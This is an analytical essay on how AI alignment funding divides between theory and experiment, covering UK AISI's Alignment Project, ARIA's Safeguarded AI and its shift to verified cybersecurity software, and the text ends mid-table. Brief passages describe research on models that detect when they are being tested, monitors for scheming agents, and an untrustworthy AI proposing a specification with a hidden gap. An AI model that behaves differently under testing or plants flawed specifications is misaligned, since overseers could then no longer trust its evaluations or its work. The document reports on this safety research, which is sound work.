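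OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. A British public body runs the project, but companies that build AI pay for a good part of it. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the grant complements the company's internal alignment work, which suggests that OpenAI did not intend it to replace its own experiments.

The amount awarded is less certain than the amount raised. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described £27m as available through the fund and promised a second round that summer, which implied that some of the money was unspent. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that the first round awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects, and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. If those figures are right, the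 average grant was about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

The fund also offers computing credits and access to venture capital, and neither February announcement gives the cash portion of the £27m. That portion affects theory's share because people proving theorems mostly need salaries, while those training models may need a lot of computing power. Venture capital also suits a company selling a monitoring tool better than a mathematician.

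UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13, for projects in eight countries. It assessed the initial applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, how readily others could act on the results, and the team's ability. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their budgets and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Applicants can explain this fairly easily if they want to prove something about a method that developers might use, but it is harder if they study idealised agents, because the results may be decades from any use.

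Canada handled its own part of the funding. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four Canadian projects would each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total would be $660,000 for the first year, or $1.32m over two years if CIFAR extends all four grants. The headline figure of $1m lies between these totals.

### Sorting the funded projects

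AISI says the Alignment Project's research agenda runs roughly from the most theoretical areas to the most empirical. But a project's area doesn't determine what it will produce, because a learning theorist may prove a bound or run a training experiment. Sorting projects by their main product is more reliable. A project is theoretical if that product, according to its description, is a mathematical model or a formal guarantee, and experimental if it is a trained system, a dataset, a measurement or a way to change a model's behaviour. Projects whose descriptions include both kinds of product, or don't make the main one clear, are doubtful cases.

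Without the full list of awardees, this comparison relies on 12 projects that UK AISI, CIFAR or the grantees have described. Five are theoretical, three are experimental and four are hard to classify.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the theoretical projects. They work on mechanism design, which asks what rules will lead people with their own interests to behave as the designer wants. In a standard example, the highest bidder in a sealed auction wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at £100 can do no better than bid £100. If she bids £70, she may lose it to someone who bids £80, and if she bids £130, she may pay £120. Bergemann and Morris plan to look for similar rules for AI systems. They will model how a system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and study what its designers should let it remember. For example,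 an AI that keeps no record of past conversations cannot use them to learn how closely a user checks its work before it misbehaves.

Ben Van Roy at Stanford will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system capable of catastrophe, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In Canada, Zhijing Jin plans to use game theory to prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Economic theorists Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University will study misalignment, robustness and trust in the design of human-AI interactions, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). The fifth theoretical project is ARC's research on estimating a network's behaviour without sampling. ARC also runs experiments, but mainly to check methods it derived mathematically.

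The clearest experimental project is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where researchers will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) says the grant will pay five people to work full-time for two years. The researchers plan to publish benchmarks, methods for reading a model's internal state, and recipes for deliberately training models to have this fault.

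LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, has a grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The project counts as experimental because LawZero's main product will be a working system, although its design resembles the prover-verifier games that complexity theorists study.

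The remaining experimental project, led by the physicist Yonatan Kahn in Toronto, will use simulated data from high-energy physics as a benchmark. Nobody knows exactly what process generates internet text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned that process or only a convenient substitute. With simulated data, researchers know every number that went into the simulation and can check whether a network has recovered them. Theorists will benefit from the data, but the project counts as experimental because it provides data rather than a theory.

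The comparison depends heavily on how one classifies the doubtful cases. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This mathematical property could help developers predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. But their grant is largely for testing the method on bigger models, including whether it can steer training towards solutions that are complex and aligned rather than simple and misaligned.

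Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta will study failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, a problem ARC also works on. Jiang plans to use established statistical tools, some of which test dangerous cases more often than they normally occur and then correct for this. Suppose one in 100,000 requests to a chatbot is of a dangerous kind, and the chatbot fails on 10% of those and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, so 1,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly find nothing. But 1,000 tests of the dangerous kind would find about 100 failures, and dividing that 10% rate by 100,000 gives the overall failure rate. Although the statistics are mathematical, the result is a measurement of a trained model. The method also requires knowing which requests are dangerous, which ARC hopes to avoid.

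Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, will develop a statistical framework to determine whether further training can reliably correct a system that has started to misbehave. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, presents both projects as ways to make AI more trustworthy, a description that fits theory and experiment equally well. John Duchi at Stanford leads a project on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. One could answer this with a theorem about how many examples are necessary, or with a survey and a trained model.

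Five of the 12 projects (42%) are clearly theoretical, and including the doubtful cases raises the share to 75%. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share of clearly theoretical projects among all 60 could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The sample was not random, because UK AISI chose three of the 12 to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and most of the others come from institutions that publicised their success. Brooks does not say whether the four Canadian projects count towards the 60.

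If all grants were the same size, the 42% would come to about £11m. But theory is often cheaper. If 25 of the 60 projects were theoretical, with grants averaging £300,000, those projects would have received £7.5m, or 28% of the money.

### Other funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that the funder gave about $12m to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is about £9m at the article's exchange rate, well under the £15m with which the Alignment Project launched. Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses that it gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

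That total covers both theory and experiments, but an earlier round of grants gives some idea of Open Philanthropy's priorities. In that round, it recommended $15.7m for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, including research on interpretability, on measuring and forecasting risks, and on better ways of using human feedback. Mathematical work on idealised agents did not obviously fit that focus.

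Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also backs the Alignment Project, is pushing scalable oversight towards experiment. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which sets out its research priorities for the year, says that most work on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, and that models are now capable enough for empirical study. Schmidt Sciences therefore wants to "catalyze empirical amplified oversight research" (amplified oversight is another name for scalable oversight) and find out whether existing proposals work in practice. UK AISI, a funder in the same coalition, has reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the mathematics of debate needs more work.

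These positions can be reconciled. If no ordinary training process can meet a theorem's conditions, that would be a good reason to run experiments, and theorists may learn which assumption to drop from an experiment in which debate fails. Schmidt Sciences also asks some mathematical questions, including which problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the funded projects "Formal Verification of Software" and "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games" alongside several on benchmarks and on attacks against AI agents.

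Industry money has gone mostly to practical tools. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reported more than $5m for 11 projects. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their visible behaviour, and another is developing a way to identify biological threats. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating AI agents and AI-generated content, topics that leave little room for pure theory.

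UK AISI also has grants that lean towards application. Its Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, offers between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The institute has also awarded 20 grants for studying how AI might disrupt systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. Neither scheme is mainly about alignment, but both show that the institute as a whole has not shifted its funding to mathematics.

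| Funder and programme | Date | Sum announced | Awards | Clearly mathematical theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, TA1.1 (theory) | 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 projects listed | All of it |
| ARIA, original TA2 (machine learning) | June 2025 | £18m | None, because ARIA cancelled it | None |
| ARIA, rest of the £59m | From 2024 | £37.5m, by subtraction | Software and applications | Perhaps £3.5m, for a second year of TA1.1 |
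| Alignment Project, at launch | July 2025 | Over £15m | None yet | Not divided |
| Alignment Project, in total | February 2026 | Over £27m | Over £27m to more than 60 projects | About £7.5m to £11m, judging by 12 projects |
| CIFAR's Canadian projects | February 2026 | $1m | $165,000 each to four projects for a year | One project of the four |
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment | 2024 | No fixed budget | About $12m | Not divided |
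| AI Safety Fund, 11 grantees | After the fund's call for proposals | Over $5m | Over $5m | Probably little |

The table leaves out several American sources, including the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, the AI Quantified programme at the defence research agency DARPA, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals. It therefore cannot show theory's share of worldwide spending.

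Private money for the older kinds of theory is harder to total because funders often give it as small grants to individuals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field by a research consultancy, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI and Coefficient Giving as funders of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Together, the four support about three full-time researchers.

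### How many people work on theory

Headcounts avoid some of the problems with budgets because they include researchers whose employers never announce a grant. Arb Research also publishes its review as a spreadsheet that divides the field into research agendas and, for many of them, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). The figures below add up these estimates for each group of agendas.

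| Group of research agendas | Papers listed | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (nine agendas) | 65 | 14 to 73, with no estimate for agent foundations |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 | 10 to 100 |
| Debate | 6 | No estimate |
| Interpretability and other work on models' internals (14 agendas) | 202 | 384 to 934 |
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100 or more |
| Evaluations of capabilities | 34 | 100 or more |

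The ranges are very wide, but those for theory and interpretability don't overlap. Even with guaranteed safe AI included, the highest total for theory is 173 people, less than half the lowest total for interpretability. Theory accounts for between 1% and 16% of the people in the two fields on the narrow definition, and up to 31% with guaranteed safe AI included. Adding red-teaming, evaluations and work on controlling AI systems to the comparison would lower these shares.

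Theory looks larger when measured by papers instead. The nine theory agendas account for 24% of the papers in the two fields, probably because a theorist can write a paper alone, while an experiment on a large model may need a team of engineers. Counting publications would therefore tend to exaggerate how many people do theory.

The headcounts have faults that could push the comparison either way. Some people appear under more than one agenda, so adding the rows counts them twice. For example, the lists for two of the interpretability agendas begin with the same names. The theory group also includes work with little mathematics, such as identifying and explaining obstacles to making an AI accept correction. On the other hand, Arb Research admits that its survey mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about, so it would miss early work on new definitions. But it would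 have to have missed several hundred theorists to reverse the result.

Safety teams at the large AI companies add to the number of experimental researchers. Arb Research estimates that these teams make up less than 5% of staff at one of five companies, less than 3% at two, less than 2% at another and less than 1% at the last. But 2.5% of a company with 4,000 employees would be 100 people, more than the highest estimate for all the theory agendas that have estimates. The names of OpenAI's teams, such as Interpretability, Robustness and Pretraining Safety, suggest that most of their work concerns trained models.

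### Theory's share under two definitions

Narrowly defined, theory is only work that clearly aims at definitions, theorems or formal arguments. Two years of ARIA's TA1.1 would cost about £7m, and the clearly theoretical part of the Alignment Project comes to about £11m if its grants are average in size. The total is £18m, or 21% of the £86m. If theorists received smaller grants, as in the example above, the total is £14.5m, or 17%.

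On a broad definition, theory also includes everything in ARIA's budget except the £18m for machine learning, as well as the doubtful projects in the sample from the Alignment Project. That gives £41m plus £20m, or 71% of the total. The broad figure seems too high because it includes pilot projects in industry. The narrow figure is closer to what most people would call theoretical research, though it excludes some of the work needed to make the theory useful.

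Annual spending is a better basis for comparison with other funders. If most of the Alignment Project's grants last two years, as the one in Tübingen does, its clearly theoretical projects cost about £5.6m a year. Adding £3.5m a year for TA1.1 brings the total to about £9m a year, which matches Transformer's estimate of what Open Philanthropy gave to all technical alignment work in 2024.

Theory funding compares less well with spending by AI companies. A company that employed 100 safety researchers, at £300,000 each a year in pay and overheads, would spend £30m a year before buying any computing power. That is more than the Alignment Project's whole first round. The £300,000 is an assumption, but salaries would have to be very low for a single large safety team to cost less than all the theory that the two British programmes fund in a year.

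### How far the money supports each view

The partial-reversal view looks strongest when the new money is compared with what theorists had before. MIRI expected to spend about $7.4m in 2020, and some of that paid for programming and administration. The clearly theoretical part of the British programmes costs about $12m a year. At £120,000 per researcher, it would pay for about 75 people. That is roughly the upper limit of Arb Research's estimate of how many people work on the theory agendas, so a sum that is small for a large AI company could double their number.

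Open Philanthropy's earlier round was for projects that used deep learning systems, whereas the Alignment Project's agenda begins with its most theoretical areas and ARIA's programme began with a call for theory. This difference matters because a funder that puts mathematics first will attract mathematicians who would not have answered a call for experiments.

Supporters of the no-reversal view can accept all this and still reply that the same years brought much more experimental work. By Arb Research's figures, at least five times as many people work on interpretability alone as on the eight theory agendas for which it gives estimates, and companies also keep large safety teams. Even in the programmes cited as evidence of a return to theory, most of ARIA's money was for software, machine learning and applications, and the Alignment Project pays for experiments on trained models. Schmidt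 Sciences now wants experiments in scalable oversight, where it thinks theory has dominated.

Neither side has a measurement from an earlier date. A headcount for 2025 shows that theory is a small part of the field, but not whether that part is growing. Finding out would require sorting an earlier year's researchers by the same rule. Suppose there were 30 theorists and 300 experimenters in 2022, and 75 theorists and 900 experimenters in 2025. The number of theorists would have more than doubled while their share fell from 9% to 8%. People could reasonably call that a revival of theory, even though the field as a whole had not shifted toward it.

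The effect of the grants also depends on what the researchers would have done without them. Bergemann and Morris had distinguished careers in economics before UK AISI funded them. Without the grant, they would most likely have done about as much mathematics but applied mechanism design to something other than AI alignment. UK AISI wanted to recruit such people, and wrote in its official grant notice that the problem would need experts "who may have never considered this topic before". Such grants increase the amount of theory in alignment without taking anyone away from experiments.

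ARC was already committed to its mathematical programme. Public money may let it hire more people or work faster, but it isn't why ARC does theory. The same is true of the five researchers in Tübingen, whose groups already studied AI safety and might have found another sponsor. Some theoretical work goes ahead without money from the British programmes. Li and colleagues, for example, who simplified the debate protocol, credited American funders and not the Alignment Project.

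If many of the grantees would have done the same work anyway, the £18m overstates how much the funding changed. If 10 of the 25 theoretical projects in the earlier example would have gone ahead with other money, the Alignment Project's net contribution was 15 projects, though the money it saved other funders may have paid for something else. Newcomers may also leave the field. A two-year grant gives an economist time to write a paper about AI, but it may be too short to make alignment her main subject.

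UK AISI could test whether its grants changed what people worked on by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. Their proposals were nearly good enough to win, so they make a fair comparison with the 60 winners. If most of the unsuccessful theorists proved the same theorems with other money instead of going back to research on auctions or particle physics, the grants paid for work that would have happened anyway.

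## How the programmes changed in 2025 and 2026

Both British programmes have changed their plans since they announced their budgets. ARIA cancelled its largest planned grant, dropped a round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. UK AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, then said it was unlikely to run one that year.

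### The cancelled machine-learning award

The original TA2 was the part of Safeguarded AI that would have trained AI to use the theorists' mathematics. ARIA (2025) offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, which had three and a half months to write full proposals, due on 1 October 2025. One proposal would then win the £18m grant.

Close to that deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer suggested stopping the competition, which Dalrymple had not considered before. ARIA's chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November.

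Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests the length of tasks that AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop would "come online soon by default", because commercial developers would produce them.

This is a good reason not to fund an AI that writes proofs, since £18m over two years is very little compared with what the large companies spend. It is a weaker reason to drop the planned test of certified controllers against uncertified ones, because better proofs from a commercial model would not show which controllers perform better. ARIA still hopes to certify controllers one day, but it has no dedicated team for the comparison.

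Funding the new laboratory would also have given ARIA control over its governance and security. ARIA has no such control over the companies whose models its researchers will now use.

### From physical systems to a new director

The original TA3 was meant to apply the programme's methods in industry. In its first phase, teams looked for suitable uses. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. In a second phase, ARIA would have funded products for physical systems such as energy networks and clinical trials.

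ARIA dropped the second phase in the months after it cancelled the machine-learning award. The second phase was meant to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan made most sense if developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, because customers would then need a safer way to use it. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this hypothesis false. The first-phase projects could still run to completion, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

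Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, replaced him as director. ARIA said the change did not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of anyone in TA1, the part of the programme that includes the theory projects. Around the same time, Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive. She had led an American programme on verified software that became the main precedent for the new plan.

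### Two reasons for a new thesis

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected, and timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. These reasons affect different parts of the original plan.

Faster progress changes who should build the AI, but it would not have ruled out a gatekeeper, because ARIA could have put a commercial model behind one. The loss of hope for an agreement does more damage to the plan, which was meant to change how states and companies behave. In Dalrymple's model of two rivals, each chooses the safe design only if it expects the other to do the same. Even if a certified grid controller worked perfectly, both rivals might still race to build uncertified AI.

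Ammann therefore redirected the programme towards what she calls societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand the harm AI might do. This goal doesn't depend on an agreement, because a water company with a verified firewall is safer even if no rival, foreign government or AI developer adopts anything similar. But a firewall doesn't make the AI itself safer, and it protects only against attacks that try to get through it.

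Ammann supports her claim about AI progress with METR's measurements and an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, but she gives no evidence about the prospects for an agreement. Dalrymple did not raise that subject in the November interview. Ammann's judgement may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell why ARIA changed its mind.

### What the new thesis keeps and gives up

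ARIA moved the £18m to TA1, now called Tooling, and renumbered the other parts, so applications, formerly TA3, became TA2. TA1 covers theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together, and the social questions that verified systems raise. Ammann does not say how the £18m is divided among these areas, so it should not all be counted as new money for theory. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all of TA1's funds and had money left only for applications.

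In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects had probably reached their planned end, given ARIA's assurance about contracts.

The theorists' aims are at least as broad as before. They still want a single framework, and it should cover even systems that take infinitely many numbers to describe, such as the temperature at every point in a room. The only restriction Ammann mentions is that the set of possible states be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces can cover it. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.

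Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd described data as tables with exact rules for combining them, and an industry of database software grew from his idea. ARIA hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

The infrastructure teams plan to store models and proofs in a database that many AI agents can edit at once. An agent could add a statement only with a proof that the checker accepts, so every theorem in the database would be true if the checker and its axioms were sound. If one of 50 agents verifying a railway signalling system changed the model of a junction, the database would recheck only what depends on that junction. It would also keep failed attempts so that other agents need not repeat them.

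Under the new thesis, ARIA is no longer trying to make gatekeepers the accepted way to deploy powerful AI. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials among possible applications, but ARIA will reach them only if the tools mature before the programme ends in late 2027.

In August 2026, ARIA also moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the old area's remit continues in full and that no active funding changed.

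The move put Safeguarded AI beside Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50m on AI agents that negotiate and make agreements for people. Scaling Trust offers each team between £100,000 and £3m for tools and fundamental research. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Scaling Trust*, the programme aims to move "from empirical to theory-driven guarantees in agentic coordination". ARIA is therefore still offering funding for new theory, though for a narrower problem than the one Dalrymple began with.

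### The turn to cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a £20m call for verified security software. AI has made attacks cheaper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them highly severe. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

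Attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. ARIA argues that this advantage comes from how people build software and need not be permanent. An attack through a network consists of data that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the program has certain properties for every possible input, no data can make it violate those properties.

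This argument leaves out attacks that trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or corrupt software before delivery. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind its proofs could stop. Preventing those attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, it estimates, but that figure assumes a complete solution, and the programme can pay for only a few verified components.

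ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one "Red Team" at £2m to £3m to attack what they build. The Blue Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, the Red Team spends a week trying to break it, and they spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. ARIA chose short cycles because it doesn't know how much AI will be able to prove in six months.

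By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. At the advertised rate of £2.5m to £3.5m per team, eight Blue Teams would cost £20m to £28m. Yet ARIA had opened a further, rolling call at the same rate on 4 September, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, so it has probably enlarged the budget or made some smaller awards. ARIA planned to answer the first applicants to this call by 30 November 2026 and warned that it might fund none of them.

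### seL4 and HACMS

ARIA's best evidence that verified software can resist real attackers comes from HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. HACMS teams put verified components into working vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew, and hired attackers, who failed to break into those components.

One of those components was seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program may read, change or send. A microkernel contains as little as possible, which makes it small enough to verify. Suppose an attacker takes over the software that runs a helicopter's camera. If the kernel provably keeps programs apart, the attacker can spoil the pictures but cannot reach the flight controls, so the engineers do not have to verify the camera software.

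This protection took a lot of work. seL4 has about 9,300 lines of code, and verifying it took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. Verifying CompCert, a compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce a security hole into a correct program.

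The processor sits below the compiler, and manufacturers often describe its behaviour only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, which two engineers can interpret differently. On processors with several cores, one core's changes may also appear to another out of order. For example, a program might write a new password and then set a flag to mark it as updated, but another core could read the new flag and still get the old password. A proof that assumed changes always appear in order would be logically valid but would not apply to that machine.

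Larger systems also need disproportionately more work, partly because any part may interfere with any other. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, or 110 times as many. Engineers avoid most of this work by keeping parts separate, as seL4 does, but not every program can be divided this way.

### Whether AI makes proof cheap

ARIA's new plan depends on AI doing most of this labour. ARIA expects a Blue Team of two to four people to work for 10 to 15 months, or 1.7 to 5 person-years in total. To match the verification of seL4, the team would have to be 5 to 16 times as productive as the people who did it. ARIA also expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles, that could reach £1.6m, around half of a typical grant.

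The most direct evidence comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. ARIA reports that standard models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Part of the gap may come from the languages, since Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver while Lean usually needs more of the proof written out.

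If AI did the tasks it succeeded at without any human labour, and the remaining tasks took people an average amount of work, total labour would fall by a factor of 5.6 in Dafny, 1.8 in Verus and 1.4 in Lean. Only the Dafny figure reaches the low end of the range a Blue Team needs. The tasks the AI fails at are probably harder than average, which would make the real savings smaller. But models have improved since 2025, and a team can let an AI try the same proof many times because the checker rejects every failed attempt.

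The benchmark also consists of separate tasks, whereas the proofs about a kernel depend on one another, so a small change to one definition can break hundreds of later steps. Success on separate tasks is therefore encouraging evidence about components but much weaker evidence about whole systems.

With AI, the effort needed to write ordinary code is falling even faster. Ammann cites MirrorCode, a 2026 Epoch AI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of tools for biologists without human help. Epoch AI estimated that the same job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate people achieved with seL4, verifying 16,000 lines would take about 46 person-years. The comparison is crude, because software for biologists rarely needs as much assurance as software for helicopters, but it shows how much faster verification must become to keep up.

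Dalrymple hopes that the AI companies will help to close the gap. ARIA will release its tools for free, and developers can use them to train new models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program passes only if it is right in every case. Better models would then make the tools more useful. Dalrymple calls this "a win-win", although a safety programme would also help companies build more capable AI.

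### Writing the right specification

The language models in the vericoding benchmark received ready-made specifications, but in practice somebody has to write them. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for communications that once went through dedicated wires. Even for a simple version of this firewall, a specification can miss a lot.

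Suppose a team first requires that no message from an unapproved sender ever reaches the control room. A firewall that blocks everything meets this requirement, so the team adds that every message from an approved sender must get through. No machine can guarantee that if messages arrive faster than it can read them, so the team sets a limit on the rate. The AI then produces a firewall that checks the sender's address on each message, with a flawless proof that it meets the requirements. But an attacker can still get a message through by putting an approved address on it.

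The team now defines an approved sender as anyone who holds a secret key. The new proof is also sound, but it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key or persuades an employee to approve her. Each version of the specification seemed reasonable until someone thought of a case it handled badly.

A program can immediately check whether a proof is valid, which makes proofs well suited to AI training and repeated attempts. But no program can check whether a specification matches what the operators of a power station want, so specifications become a larger part of the work as proofs get faster. If a project needs one week for the specification and nine for the proof, an AI that makes the proof 100 times faster reduces the total to about 1.1 weeks. The specification's share of the time rises from 10% to over 90%, so making the AI even faster would save almost no time.

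ARIA acknowledges that specifications can be incomplete and that real attacks may fall outside a team's assumptions. It plans to consult infrastructure operators, and it pays the Red Team to look for what the proofs leave out. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, so it can concentrate on the assumptions. A successful attack shows the team exactly which assumption was wrong, but a week without one is only weak evidence that a system is safe from an attacker who has a year.

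ARIA also wants AI to help people write and question specifications, which is a weakness in the new plan. An untrustworthy AI cannot get a false proof past the checker, but it could suggest a specification with a subtle gap and then prove that its program meets it. Ammann accepts that the benefit of AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question. The programme therefore depends partly on other alignment research, including the kind that UK AISI funds.

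### The Alignment Project's missing second round

When the UK government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, it said that a second round was "due to open this summer". In March, UK AISI said on the project's website that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. By August, it had replaced that message with a notice that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but it expected to offer other academic grants and directed researchers to its grants page.

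UK AISI gave no reason for the delay in the notice. It could be due to money, staff time, the quality of the first round or a change of priorities, and the implications for theory depend on which. The notice does not cut funding for existing projects, and it leaves open a similar programme in 2027. But anyone who had spent the spring preparing a proposal had no second round to enter that summer.

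On 24 October 2026, the British government promised the institute an extra £120m, according to The Straits Times. A second round as large as the first would cost less than a quarter of that, even without other funders. However, the newspaper describes the institute as a body that tests powerful models before their release, and does not say whether any of the money is for alignment grants. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government says it is spending on AI security so that infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. That is close to ARIA's new aim of societal resilience.

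Some theoretical research has funding for a little longer. ALTER (2026), the organisation through which Kosoy is paid, reports that money from AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy supports her group until about the end of 2027. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ends at the same time, and ARIA is considering another funding call in 2027, but for applied work.

### Retreat from theory, or theory finding users

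One can read these changes as a retreat from theory. ARIA's open calls in Safeguarded AI are for products, and ARIA judges applicants partly on whether they can get their software widely used. The £20m for cybersecurity is nearly three times what two years of the theory projects probably cost. UK AISI has not repeated the round that brought mathematicians into alignment research. Someone who holds the no-reversal view would expect funders to behave this way, trying theory for a year or two and then asking for something that works.

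ARIA paid for the change by moving £18m from machine learning to the part of the programme that includes theory. It took no money from its theorists, who kept their contracts. Mathematics also normally gains users as it matures. For example, HACMS had a microkernel to install only because other people had first worked out how to prove things about programs.

The cybersecurity teams may not use the new theory, which weakens this more hopeful reading. A proof about a firewall needs logic, a model of the processor and a description of the attacker, and engineers had tools for such proofs before ARIA existed. Such proofs seldom need a framework that combines continuous currents, random weather and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's theorists developed that framework for power grids and epidemics, the kinds of application that lost their second phase. The timing is also awkward, because the theorists'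 full specification was due in September 2026, the month the first cybersecurity projects were to start.

Formal verification has therefore found users, but it is not yet clear that ARIA's new mathematics has. Ammann describes the theory as a long-term bet and the cybersecurity projects as a test of what current tools can do, so she may not expect the projects to use the theory soon. They could begin to use it if the teams move on to hardware and then to machines that combine software with physical processes, as she hopes. A team verifying a medical device in late 2027 would provide good evidence that the theory is useful if it chose the theorists' language over an older one. If every team were still using Lean, Dafny and Rust at the end, ARIA would have shown that verification is valuable, but not that it needs the new theory.

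## Whether this is the kind of theory the field had moved away from

ARIA's cybersecurity teams prove facts about particular programs, whereas MIRI's theorists proved facts about ideal reasoners that nobody could build. People who consider the new work a different kind of theory argue that most of the new funding supports work that differs from the older work in this way, so it is misleading to say that theory has returned. The best reply is that many of the people, questions and mathematical tools are the same as before.

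### Six results compared

The table compares logical induction, the 2016 result about a reasoner that no quick trader can exploit, with five kinds of work that the British programmes fund or ask researchers to extend.

| Result | What it is about | What it idealises | Worst case or typical case | What could show it to be useless | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | An ideal reasoner | Computing power and unlimited time | Worst case: every polynomial-time trader | No finite observation | Other theorists |
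| Infra-Bayesian regret bound | An ideal learner | The learner's list of hypotheses, and its chance to recover from mistakes | Worst case: everything the true hypothesis allows | Proof that realistic problems take too long to compute | Designers of future learning algorithms |
| Prover-estimator debate | A training protocol | Training that reaches equilibrium, reliable judges and stable arguments | Worst case over provers, average over questions | Trained debaters that win with wrong answers | AI developers |
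| Certificate for a neural controller | One controller in a modelled environment | The environment | Worst case: every state in the model | More failures than the certificate allows | Engineers of grids and aircraft |
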